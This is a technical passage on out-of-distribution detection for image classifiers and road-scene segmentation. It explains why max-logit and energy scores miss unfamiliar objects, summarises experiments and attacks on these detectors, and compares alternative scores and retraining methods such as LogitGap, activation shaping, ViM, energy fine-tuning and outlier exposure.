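Suppose each $h_j$ is positive when some visual pattern is present and zero otherwise. A new object usually has fewer of the patterns that count towards any one known class, so its largest logit is lower. The network has no feature for an entirely new pattern, because detecting it would not have helped in training, so the pattern can't lower the logit directly.

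For example, suppose the bicycle logit is the sum of 4 for wheels, 3 for a frame and 3 for handlebars. A complete bicycle gets 10. A bicycle behind a hedge, with only its handlebars showing, gets 3. A handcart with spoked wheels and a push bar that resembles handlebars gets 7. With a threshold of 6, the detector flags the hidden bicycle and accepts the cart. The cart's large wooden box doesn't change the score unless it activates features that count against bicycles.

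So the hypothesis predicts that the detector will miss new objects that share enough features with a known class, and will raise false alarms for familiar objects that are partly hidden. It should also miss a new object in a photograph that contains a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the max-logit high. This last problem affects a segmentation network less because it scores each pixel separately, but each pixel's features still depend on the surrounding area.

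*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the first kind of error the "familiarity trap". New classes that closely resemble the training classes tend to get a known label with high confidence. This also helps explain why near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect.

### Experiments on the familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer counted active features, meaning those with an activation above 1, in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the training classes averaged about ten active features, while images of the other four classes averaged about six.

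They then tested which features were responsible for the lower scores. They trained a network on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, with extra training images from ImageNet, and held out seven classes as new ones. In each image of a known class, they blurred the object but left the background sharp. Any feature that became less active must have depended on the object. The hypothesis's familiar features are the ones in this group that have a positive weight for the class.

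For the new image with the lowest max-logit, weak familiar features accounted for a 6.2 drop in the logit from the class average, and all other features accounted for a further 1.3. Across the 857 images of new objects, familiar features explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the highest-scoring new images, these features contributed more than in an average image of the known class. This is direct evidence of how confident wrong predictions arise, but it comes from one network whose max-logit AUROC was only 67.1%.

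In a test of occlusion on the same images, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0% when the known objects were blurred and the new ones left sharp. The direction of the change fits the hypothesis, but blurring a whole object is an extreme form of occlusion. If nobody could recognise the object, flagging it might be the right response. Hiding a quarter or half of each object would tell us more about everyday false alarms.

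The hypothesis also led Dietterich and Guyer to predict that max-logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features that have nothing to do with the predicted class. Max-logit had an AUROC of 88.3% on the CIFAR-10 split, compared with 59.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, and 81.8% compared with 63.5% on ImageNet with easier new classes. Li and colleagues found further evidence that irrelevant features matter. When they kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unexpected images, the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points of AUROC on average, but they needed the unexpected images to choose those directions. For one transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

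Their third prediction was that training on additional classes would produce better features. For ten known classes from CIFAR-100, training on 80 further classes raised the AUROC of max-logit from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score used only the ten original logits. But the 90-class network also had nine times as many training images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied features from the effect of more data.

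The experiments support the hypothesis fairly well for convolutional networks of modest size. The blurring analysis is the strongest evidence because it examines the features themselves. However, the three predictions also follow from other plausible explanations.

### Inputs far from the training data

An input can score high without visibly resembling any known class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many common networks make predictions with nearly 100% confidence on inputs far enough from all their training data.

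The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, and within each one the logits are

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a ray from the origin.
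2. Each region is convex, so the ray can't leave a region and come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in a single one.
3. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Writing $s_k = v_k \cdot x$ for the slope of class $k$, we have $z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$.
4. If class $m$ has the largest slope, its softmax probability is

$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne m} e^{\alpha(s_k - s_m) + a_k - a_m}}$$

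Every $s_k - s_m$ in the sum is negative, so the sum shrinks towards zero and the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes exactly the same $v_k$, so the largest slope is unique for almost every $x$. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption everywhere. The network can include convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. The theorem doesn't cover a standard Vision Transformer, because its attention and normalisation layers aren't piecewise linear.

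Hein and colleagues proved this only for softmax confidence. For max-logit, step 3 gives $M = \alpha s_m + a_m$, which grows without limit only if $s_m$ is positive. The energy score at $T = 1$ behaves the same way, because it differs from max-logit by $-\log p_m$, which shrinks to zero. If $s_m$ is negative, both scores fall without limit while softmax confidence still approaches 100%.

Suppose a network's three logits are $0.5\alpha + 1$, $0.1\alpha + 3$ and $-0.6\alpha + 2$ once the ray has reached its last region.

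| $\alpha$ | Logits | Softmax confidence | Max-logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5, 3.5, −1 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 6, 4, −4 | 0.88 | 6 | 6.13 |
| 20 | 11, 5, −10 | 0.998 | 11 | 11.00 |
| 40 | 21, 7, −22 | > 0.999 | 21 | 21.00 |

Subtracting 0.7 from every slope would leave the confidences unchanged, but the max-logit at $\alpha = 40$ would be −7, so the detector would flag the input.

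Ordinary training makes a positive largest slope more likely. The gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the logits add up to zero, so its changes to the last-layer weights for each feature also add up to zero over the classes. If the weights start small and weight decay keeps shrinking them, their sum over the classes stays near zero. Dietterich and Guyer observed this in their network. The slopes $s_k$ then also add up to about zero, so the largest one must be positive unless they are all close to zero. In such a network, max-logit and energy grow without limit in almost every direction.

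### How far this matters for real images

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, so a real image can move only a limited distance outwards along a ray. To test how far an input has to go, Hein and colleagues multiplied 10,000 images of random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

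These inputs are no longer valid images, so the researchers also moved every pixel value back into the allowed range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. So a model can be highly confident on meaningless inputs even when their pixel values are valid. But the images were very unnatural. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the pixel values would be at the maximum, which makes the image almost white with scattered specks. A broken or overexposed camera might produce a similar image, but an unexpected object, such as a dog on a road, wouldn't.

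The theorem shows that logits need not fall as inputs become less like the training data, but it doesn't establish how often a detector will miss real objects. Logits do fall this way in other designs, such as radial basis function networks, which build them from terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Hein and colleagues show that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probability far from those points.

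They also conclude that methods working on the classifier's output can't identify these distant inputs, which is too strong for max-logit and energy. Those scores may fall, as in the example with lower slopes, or become suspiciously high. If max-logits on familiar inputs never exceed 20, a score of 500 is a good reason to flag an input, though the usual rule of flagging only low scores would accept it. An upper threshold would catch such cases with almost no drawback, but it wouldn't catch the obstacle that looks like road, which has an ordinary max-logit of 12.3.

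### Deliberately altered images

Well before the newer scores appeared, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that a threshold on softmax probability helped somewhat in rejecting unknown objects but didn't solve the problem of "fooling images". A network labels these images confidently although people can't recognise anything in them.

Enevoldsen and colleagues studied how easily an attacker could defeat max-logit. They used a small convolutional network trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, with the other 180 classes as new ones. The attacker had full access to the network's parameters and could make limited changes to an image's pixels, either to make new objects look familiar or to make familiar objects look new. Without any attack, max-logit had an AUROC of 83%.

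When the attacker knew which images showed new objects and altered only those, a simple attack reduced the AUROC to 12% and a stronger one reduced it to 1%. At 1%, the detector ranked almost every new object as more familiar than almost every familiar one. When the attacker altered only the familiar images, the simple attack reduced the AUROC to 34% and the stronger one reduced it to 6%.

These results fit the familiarity hypothesis. An attacker can raise the max-logit by strengthening the features of only one class, but may have to weaken the features of several to lower it. The attacks could push the median max-logit above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but not below the 1st.

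When the attacker altered all images in the same way, without knowing which were new, attempts to raise the scores lowered the AUROC surprisingly little. The scores of familiar images rose too, so the ranking stayed mostly the same. But AUROC doesn't measure performance at a fixed threshold, and a working detector uses a threshold that was set on unaltered images. If more than half of all images score above the old 99th percentile, most of the new objects are likely to pass as familiar.

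Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried using the change in max-logit under attack as a detection score. Its AUROC was 81%, slightly below that of plain max-logit. The two scores were strongly correlated, so measuring the change seems to have added little information.

The study covers one dataset, one network and one score, and its main figures come from a single split of the classes, but softmax confidence has a similar weakness. Hein and colleagues found that softmax confidence in their CIFAR-10 network separated noise from familiar images with an AUROC of 82.7%, which fell to 3.5% after they altered the noise to raise the confidence. These experiments are a strong reason not to rely on the scores against an attacker who can alter the input, but they don't show how often an ordinary obstacle would produce the same effect by accident.

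### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues generalise from cases like the dogs, arguing that it is a mistake in principle to detect unexpected inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. Logit-based scores measure the network's certainty about which known label to choose, but the detector's user wants to know whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. Certainty about the label can be low for a familiar input and high for an unexpected one, and no adjustment to the formula removes this mismatch.

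The evidence for the first mismatch comes from ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. These images are familiar by definition, but the networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. The scores separated them from the unfamiliar objects of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

For the second mismatch, they tested 14 networks on three sets of unexpected images. With a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, an average of 66.5% of the unexpected ones passed on softmax confidence, and more than 60% passed on max-logit and energy. On photographs of striped textures, all the scores did about as well as guessing.

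Li and colleagues argue that modelling the probability density of familiar inputs, instead of the labels, also measures the wrong quantity. In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unexpected ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar density treats inputs far from 0 in either direction as unexpected, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger numbers as more unexpected gives 92.1%, because the unexpected inputs are shifted upwards.

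The better rule depends on knowing where the unexpected inputs are. If they were centred on −2 instead, the rule's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the density model's would still be 85.5%. The ideal score is the ratio of the two densities, $p(x \mid \text{unexpected})/p(x \mid \text{familiar})$, but familiar data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

Li and colleagues apply similar reasoning to uncertainty about the network's parameters, which ensembles are meant to capture. They argue that unlimited familiar data would eliminate this uncertainty, but unexpected objects would still exist. They demonstrate the effect with a single linear layer on fixed features. The argument is less convincing for a whole deep network, because even unlimited familiar data doesn't determine the network's outputs on other images. Two networks could give the same outputs for every familiar image and different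 outputs for dogs. Li and colleagues also examine extra training with unexpected examples, an added "unknown" class and larger models, and find that each can help but none removes the basic mismatch.

### Replies in defence of the scores

A score can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity, just as a smoke alarm is useful because smoke usually, though not always, means fire. In the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, the scores reached AUROCs of around 90% for far-OOD images on three of the four training sets. Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that simple scores remain competitive. Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on the application.

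Their description also fits softmax confidence better than it fits max-logit and energy. Max-logit can stay high when two labels fit equally well, so it measures how strong the evidence is for the best label. That is closer to familiarity than to certainty. This reply does more to correct the theory than to defend the scores, because max-logit and energy still accepted more than 60% of the unexpected images in the same tests.

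Some of the evidence is also open to challenge. The two-class and three-class networks distinguish far fewer classes than most classifiers in use, so their features are unusually poor at describing other objects. Striped textures are one category from a larger set, and some of the photographs might show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies how two sentences are related, using pairs written about image captions as the unexpected inputs. Max-logit accepted 95.0% of these pairs, which is no better than guessing. But the pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so under the class-based definition that Chan and colleagues use for road scenes, they are familiar inputs that a good detector should accept.

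One study trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unexpected images and treated its remaining error as the lowest possible for any feature-based detector. Even with the largest network tested, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The classifier is a demanding comparison because it has information that a real detector lacks, but its error is not a true limit, since a curved boundary might separate the same features better.

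Larger and better-trained networks reduce the problem. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that detection with softmax confidence generally improved as ImageNet accuracy rose, although results on ImageNet-OOD varied more above an accuracy of about 75%. They attribute part of the improvement to varied training data, which gives a network features beyond those needed to tell cars from trucks. Some of the best networks had an unfair advantage because their earlier training included the classes later used as unexpected inputs.

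A defender of these scores can also point out that the critique offers no ready replacement. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But that estimate requires some assumption about the other distribution, and they say that getting representative examples of it is unrealistic in cases such as autonomous driving. Every detector trained without unexpected inputs has this difficulty.

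When an unexpected object has the same logits as a familiar one, no formula for combining those logits can tell the two apart. This follows from the algebra, so it is much harder to dispute than the broader claim that the whole approach is worthless. The experiments don't establish that broader claim.

### Finding out what the misses have in common

An AUROC or FPR95 gives the size of the problem but no information about its cause. To find the cause, someone has to look at the missed objects. The following routine uses the validation data, so that the final test set stays untouched:

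1. Score all the unexpected inputs and sort them from highest to lowest. For segmentation, use one entry per object, such as the median score of its pixels. Otherwise a single large object can fill the top of the list.
2. Remove any high-scoring entries that turn out to show a known class.
3. Group the remaining misses by predicted label. For each label, divide the number of misses by the number of unexpected inputs that received the label.
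4. Inspect each group next to two others with the same label: familiar inputs with similar scores, and unexpected inputs that the detector caught. Look at shape, texture, size, position and background, and check for a familiar object in the same image.
5. Test the suspected cause by changing the image. Blur the object, then restore it and blur the background. If the score stays high without the object, the background is producing it.
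6. Compare the length of each missed object's feature vector, and its angle to the weights of the predicted class, with the typical values for that class.
7. Repeat the inspection with the lowest-scoring familiar inputs. Look especially for hidden objects, poor light and images with several valid labels.

Step 3 matters because a single average can hide large differences. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that detection performance can vary dramatically from class to class. The table gives an example with invented results.

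| Predicted label | Unexpected objects | Missed | Share missed | What the missed objects share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 400 | 60 | 15% | Flat, grey and low in contrast |
| Person | 80 | 40 | 50% | Upright shape, such as statues |
| Car | 120 | 12 | 10% | Nothing obvious |

The network labels more of the missed objects as road than as any other class, but an object that it labels as a person is far more likely to be missed. The road misses may still be more dangerous, because a car may not stop for a grey box that the network labels as road.

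Training a simple classifier on the network's features to separate the missed objects from familiar inputs with the same label can also help to decide what to change. Only its results on kinds of object that it didn't train on are informative, because with only 40 examples and 2,048 features it will separate its own training examples perfectly. If it works on new kinds of object, the features contain information that the logits have lost, and a score that uses the features may catch these objects. If it fails, the network probably has to learn better features first.

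## Changing the model or the score when the baseline fails

The right repair depends on where the network loses the difference between an unexpected object and a familiar one. If the logits below the maximum still differ, another formula for the score may be enough. If only the features differ, the score has to use them. If the features match too, the network needs different training. It makes sense to try the repairs in this order because each takes more data, computation or work than the last.

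### Other formulas for the same logits

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes LogitGap, which is the max-logit minus the average of the next-highest logits. With the logits sorted so that $z_{(1)}$ is the largest, the score is

$$G_N = z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} z_{(j)}$$

For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the max-logit averaged 9.02 on CIFAR-10 images and 7.69 on CIFAR-100 images, a difference of 1.33. The other logits averaged −0.12 and 0.40, so subtracting their average from the max-logit widens the difference to 1.85.

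The user has to choose $N$, and the paper suggests 20% of the classes for large label sets and half for small ones. Alternatively, the user can blend the features of 100 familiar images in pairs to imitate unexpected inputs, then pick the $N$ at which the average of the lower logits differs most between the familiar images and the blends. For ImageNet, the first method gave $N = 200$ and the second gave $N = 88$, with almost the same results.

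A much smaller $N$ can bring back the problem with similar classes. In the earlier example, a dog photograph had a logit of 10 for the correct breed, 9 for 19 other breeds and 0 for everything else, and an unexpected object had one logit of 6 and the rest 0. With $N = 200$, the dog's LogitGap is 9.1 and the object's is 6, so the dog correctly scores higher. With $N = 20$, the dog's LogitGap falls to 1 and the object's stays at 6, so the object scores higher.

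FPR95 is the share of unexpected images accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, LogitGap reduced the average FPR95 from 48.23% with max-logit to 34.91%. But softmax confidence already reached 37.17% on this network, so most of the gain came from replacing an unsuitable baseline. On CIFAR-100, LogitGap beat max-logit by less than one point. With CLIP on ImageNet, the version that selects $N$ automatically reduced FPR95 from 77.47% to 74.92% and raised AUROC from 76.96% to 79.41%.

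LogitGap has more in common with softmax confidence than the paper suggests. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither score. The paper's example of what the softmax discards is two sets of logits, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both have a softmax confidence of 0.70. Their LogitGaps are also equal to two decimal places, at 1.54, and only their max-logits, 0.56 and 0.98, differ clearly.

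The paper also proves that LogitGap accepts no more unexpected inputs than softmax confidence does when the softmax temperature is above $2(K-1)$, or 1,998 for 1,000 classes. At such temperatures, softmax confidence is close to $\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{(1)} - \bar z}{T}\right)$, where $\bar z$ is the mean logit, so it ranks inputs almost exactly as LogitGap with $N = K$ does. The proof therefore gives little reason to prefer LogitGap, and the experiments are better evidence for it.

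Shijo and colleagues let the network determine which lower logits to use and whether to add or subtract them. Their score, ATLI, is

$$A = \tilde z_{(1)} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i\,\tilde z_{(i)}$$

Here $\tilde z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest logit, standardised with the mean and standard deviation of the $i$-th largest logit on training images. $M$ is a set of positions in the sorted list, and each sign $s_i$ is +1 or −1. The setup works as follows:

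1. Make artificial unexpected inputs. Half are equal blends of two training images, and half are feature vectors drawn from outside the usual range of the training features.
2. Measure how well the logit at each position separates these inputs from training images.
3. Keep the best positions, as many as 10% of the number of classes.
4. Give a position a positive sign if its logit is higher on average for the training images, and a negative sign otherwise.

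Across six ImageNet networks, ATLI raised the average AUROC from 81.9% with max-logit to 86.9% and reduced FPR95 from 54.5% to 47.8%. The setup worked almost as well with 1,000 training images as with 100,000. Using positions 10 to 80 for every network gave nearly the same AUROC but a higher FPR95 of 50.2%. On MobileNetV3, plain energy had a slightly lower FPR95 than ATLI, so the artificial inputs don't always lead to the best choice.

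A different correction deals with classes whose logits are always high. *TriScore* computes the mean $\mu_k$ of each class's logit over all familiar validation images and subtracts it before computing the energy score:

$$S_{\text{centred}} = T \log \sum_k e^{(z_k - \mu_k)/T}$$

Standardised max-logit uses only the images that receive label $k$, but $\mu_k$ averages over every image. Most of these show something else, so $\mu_k$ estimates the background level of the logit. The correction didn't help by itself, with an average AUROC of 81.3% over four ImageNet networks, compared with 81.8% for plain energy.

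The same comparison includes an independent test of LogitGap with $N = 5$ under another name, defined as the margin between the largest logit and the average of the next four. This score had an AUROC of 84.0%. Its FPR95, the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unexpected ones, was 50.9%, compared with 63.2% for plain energy.

The full TriScore method adds two signals from outside the logits. One estimates how far the network's late features would have to move before this margin disappeared. The other measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped. The method standardises the three signals using familiar images and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the current input.

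On ordinary unexpected images, TriScore's average AUROC was 82.7%, no better than max-logit's 82.8%. On images that an attacker had altered to make the classifier fail, TriScore had the highest AUROC of all the methods on each network, but only 62% to 72%. These attacks targeted only the classifier, and according to the paper, TriScore does not withstand an attacker who targets it directly.

### Reshaping the features before scoring

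A score that uses the features can separate two inputs with the same logits. Activation shaping does this by changing the feature vector, or using it to rescale the logits, before computing the energy score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that these methods often need no statistics from familiar data.

One of the simplest is LTS, from Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For each image, it works like this:

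1. Take the feature vector $h$ from just before the last layer.
2. Add up all the features.
3. Add up only the largest 5% of them.
4. Divide the first sum by the second and square the result to get a factor $r$.
5. Multiply every logit by $r$ and compute the energy score.

$$r = \left(\frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } 5\%} h_j}\right)^2$$

Suppose a network has 20 features, so the top 5% is a single feature. A truck's features add up to 12, and the largest is 3, so $r$ is 16. An unexpected object's features also add up to 12, but the largest is 6, so $r$ is 4. If both inputs have the logits (8, 0, 0), their energy scores are both about 8 before scaling. After scaling, the truck's score is 128 and the unexpected object's is 32.

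The method relies on an earlier finding that unexpected images often produce a few abnormally strong features in convolutional networks. An unexpected object with features as evenly spread as a truck's would get the same factor as the truck.

Related methods use the same pattern to change the features instead of the logits. ReAct caps every feature at a limit taken from training data. ASH sets the weakest features to zero, and some versions then strengthen the rest. SCALE keeps all the features and multiplies them by the exponential of the ratio in step 4. ReAct and ASH can change the predicted label, but a system can avoid this by taking the label from the original logits. LTS never changes the label, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

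Djurisic and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet networks with four sets of unexpected images. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for five of their eight networks. ASH-S is a version of ASH that rescales the remaining features.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | ASH-S | SCALE | LTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.8 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.7 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
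| ViT-B/16 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 16.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 |
| Swin-B | 81.4 | 64.9 | 17.8 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 82.0 | 80.0 | 34.9 | 81.4 | 81.9 |

Shaping performs much better than the energy score on the two convolutional networks. On the Vision Transformer, however, ASH-S ranks most unexpected images as more familiar than most images that are actually familiar.

The sign of the features explains much of this. In the convolutional networks above, the features before the last layer are never negative, so their sum is at least as large as the sum of the top 5%. In the transformers, positive and negative features can cancel. If all the features add up to −6 and the top 5% add up to 3, the ratio is −2, and squaring it gives the same factor as a ratio of +2. Djurisic and colleagues therefore set negative features to zero before computing $r$ for these networks. This made LTS usable on them, but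 LTS didn't beat softmax confidence on any of the last three networks in the table.

*CORE* (2026) gives a related explanation for ASH's failure on transformers. ASH assumes that most features are inactive, but the normalisation layers in transformers spread activity across the features, so the weak ones that ASH removes may matter. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ASH and SCALE also fail on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose final features can be negative. Other methods depend on a particular layer. *DAVIS* (2026), for example, uses activations from before a convolutional network averages them over the image, so it doesn't directly apply to early Vision Transformers, which classify from a separate token.

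A network's training matters as well as its architecture. On the ResNet-50d that Shijo and colleagues tested, LTS had an AUROC of 73.8%, almost the same as plain energy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), apparently the study of 56 ResNet-50 networks mentioned earlier, also tests four Vision Transformers. Scores based on feature distances still worked fairly well across these networks, but activation shaping became substantially worse. These results are a reason to check whether a network's features can be negative before using a shaping method, and then to test the method on that exact network.

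Published results may also overstate how well these methods work. *Ranked Activation Shift* points out that several of them need a setting tuned on unexpected images. Djurisic and colleagues recommend a setting of 5% for LTS on all their networks, but they compared the possible values on the same kinds of unexpected images as in their main tests.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features. It sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, since these most affect the predicted class, and estimates the new logits without running the later layers again.

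In the earlier example, a bicycle's logit of 10 comes from wheels (4), a frame (3) and handlebars (3). A round metal grille could activate only the wheel feature, but so strongly that its bicycle logit is also 10. Removing the wheel feature leaves the bicycle with 6 and the grille with 0. The handcart with wheels and a push bar falls from 7 to 3, so its gap from the bicycle stays at 3. The method can catch an error caused by a few features, but it helps less with objects that share many features with a known class.

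With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score had an FPR95 of 26.55%, which the method reduced to 7.91%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 68.45% to 23.15%. The method needs a backward pass, but only through the later layers. If only one linear layer remains, the gradient is the weight vector of the predicted class, so the method removes the same features from every input assigned to that class.

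Combining shaping methods often adds little. Gu and colleagues found that adding ASH to their own method made it worse on both datasets. Adding ReAct to LTS reduced FPR95 on ResNet-50 only from 19.9% to 19.7%, and raised it on MobileNetV2 from 29.8% to 33.6%. Djurisic and colleagues present this as a good combination because it clearly beats ReAct alone.

### Measuring how unusual the features are

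Other methods compare the features directly with those of the training images. ViM looks for variation that is rare in the training data. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then measures the length $\|r\|$ of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them. The score subtracts this from the energy score:

$$V = S_1 - \alpha\,\|r\|$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the average max-logit on the training data divided by the average $\|r\|$, which puts the two terms on a similar scale. If these averages are 12 and 4, $\alpha$ is 3. A truck with an energy score of 12 and a residual of 4 then gets a ViM score of 0. A dog with the same energy score but a residual of 6 gets −6, so the detector can separate the two even if the dog's logits are identical to the truck's.

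A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to, for example, the 50th-closest one. A large distance suggests an unexpected input. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the feature distribution, but it needs a lot of memory. *TriScore* puts the stored features of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes, depending on the network. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector took 380 seconds, compared with 65 for TriScore, 46 for ViM and 19 for max-logit. Searching for neighbours at every pixel of a street scene would take far longer.

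Feature distances detect some unexpected inputs well and others poorly. On a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 97.1% on textures, compared with 88.4% for max-logit. On SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet, its AUROC was only 62.6%, compared with 72.5% for max-logit.

ViM had an average AUROC of 86.7% across the six networks Shijo and colleagues tested, about five points above max-logit, but it did worse than max-logit on MobileNetV3 by both measures. *CORE* criticises ViM for combining the two kinds of evidence into one number, which makes it hard to tell which part failed. Logging the energy score and the residual separately solves much of this problem.

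None of these methods can detect an object whose features match those of a known class, like the dogs that one network could hardly distinguish from cats. In such cases, the network has to learn features that separate the two.

### Fine-tuning with an energy loss

Liu and colleagues also proposed a way to train a classifier so that its energy scores separate familiar from unexpected inputs. It starts from a trained classifier and continues training on two sets of images, the usual labelled ones and a set of auxiliary outliers. Written for the energy score $S$, the loss is

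$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\left[\max(0,\; a - S_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\; S_{\text{out}} - b)^2\right]$$

averaged over the images. $S_{\text{in}}$ is the energy score of a familiar image, $S_{\text{out}}$ is that of an outlier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the energy terms. The margins $a$ and $b$ are the desired levels, with $a$ above $b$. (Liu and colleagues write the loss in terms of free energy, so their margins have the opposite signs.)

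With a margin of 23 for familiar images and 5 for outliers, a familiar image that scores 20 and an outlier that scores 8 each add a penalty of 9. Familiar images above 23 and outliers below 5 add no penalty, so training stops pushing their scores further apart.

Unlike cross-entropy, the energy terms change when all the logits shift together, so training now controls the level of the scores too.

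In the tests described earlier, fine-tuning reduced the energy score's average FPR95 (the share of unexpected images accepted) from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, and the fine-tuned network takes no longer to run.

The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after images that also appear in CIFAR were removed. A collection this broad probably contains scenes and textures like those in the test sets, so the results are weaker evidence about objects unlike anything in the collection.

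### When the training outliers don't resemble the test ones

Outlier exposure, a similar method, trains the network to give all classes nearly equal probability on auxiliary images. Its benefits can be uneven. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares it with scores from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with the same convention.

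| Unexpected images | Softmax confidence | Max-logit | LogitGap | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.10 | 66.60 | 49.17 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.25 | 56.06 | 39.91 | 2.50 |
| MNIST (digits) | 23.63 | 25.06 | 22.56 | 25.89 |
| SVHN | 25.80 | 35.09 | 25.41 | 1.10 |
| Textures | 34.96 | 51.71 | 33.00 | 10.61 |
| Places365 | 42.26 | 54.84 | 39.38 | 13.48 |
| Average | 37.17 | 48.23 | 34.91 | 14.90 |

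Outlier exposure has by far the best average, but it is the worst of the four on handwritten digits. The comparison follows the OpenOOD protocol, which takes its auxiliary images for CIFAR from ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's images also come from ImageNet, which may explain the 2.50% on that test set. A test set that resembles the auxiliary images can make the method look more general than it is.

MixOE, a variant of outlier training that mixes the outliers with familiar images, gave an average FPR95 of 39.52% with softmax confidence, slightly worse than the network without outlier training. Replacing softmax confidence with LogitGap on the MixOE network reduced this to 31.23%, so the choice of score can still matter after retraining.

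As with the methods Bisgin and colleagues tested, the final test should include kinds of object that don't appear in the auxiliary images, with separate results for those objects.

### Training without outliers

Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, needs only the usual labelled images. Under cross-entropy, a network can keep lowering its loss on a correctly classified image by making all the logits larger. For example, doubling the logits (4, 1, 0) reduces the loss from 0.066 to 0.003, although the image hasn't changed. LogitNorm prevents this by dividing the logits by the length of the logit vector during training:

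$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|)}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how confident the network can become. Doubling the logits now leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the logits' relative sizes. This can help when training has made the network overconfident on both familiar and unexpected inputs.

The LogitNorm loss doesn't constrain the length of the logit vector, which max-logit and energy both depend on. Both scores may therefore get better or worse, so it makes sense to compare them with softmax confidence computed from the normalised logits. LogitNorm usually requires training the network from scratch, and it gives the network no examples of unexpected objects.

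Even a routine design choice, such as the activation function that each unit applies to its input, can have a large effect. *DAVIS* compares CIFAR-10 networks with different activation functions. Energy's FPR95 was 35.61% with the common ReLU function and 21.46% with GELU, a smoother alternative. Applying ReAct to the ReLU network reduced FPR95 only to 30.14%. Someone who has to retrain anyway could test a different activation function before collecting outliers.

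### Retraining a segmentation network

Maximised entropy applies outlier exposure to road scenes. Its training set combines ordinary street scenes with photographs from COCO that show none of the known classes. On street pixels it uses cross-entropy, and on outlier pixels it adds

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

This term is smallest when all $K$ classes have the same probability. The detector then flags pixels with high entropy, meaning their probabilities are spread over many classes.

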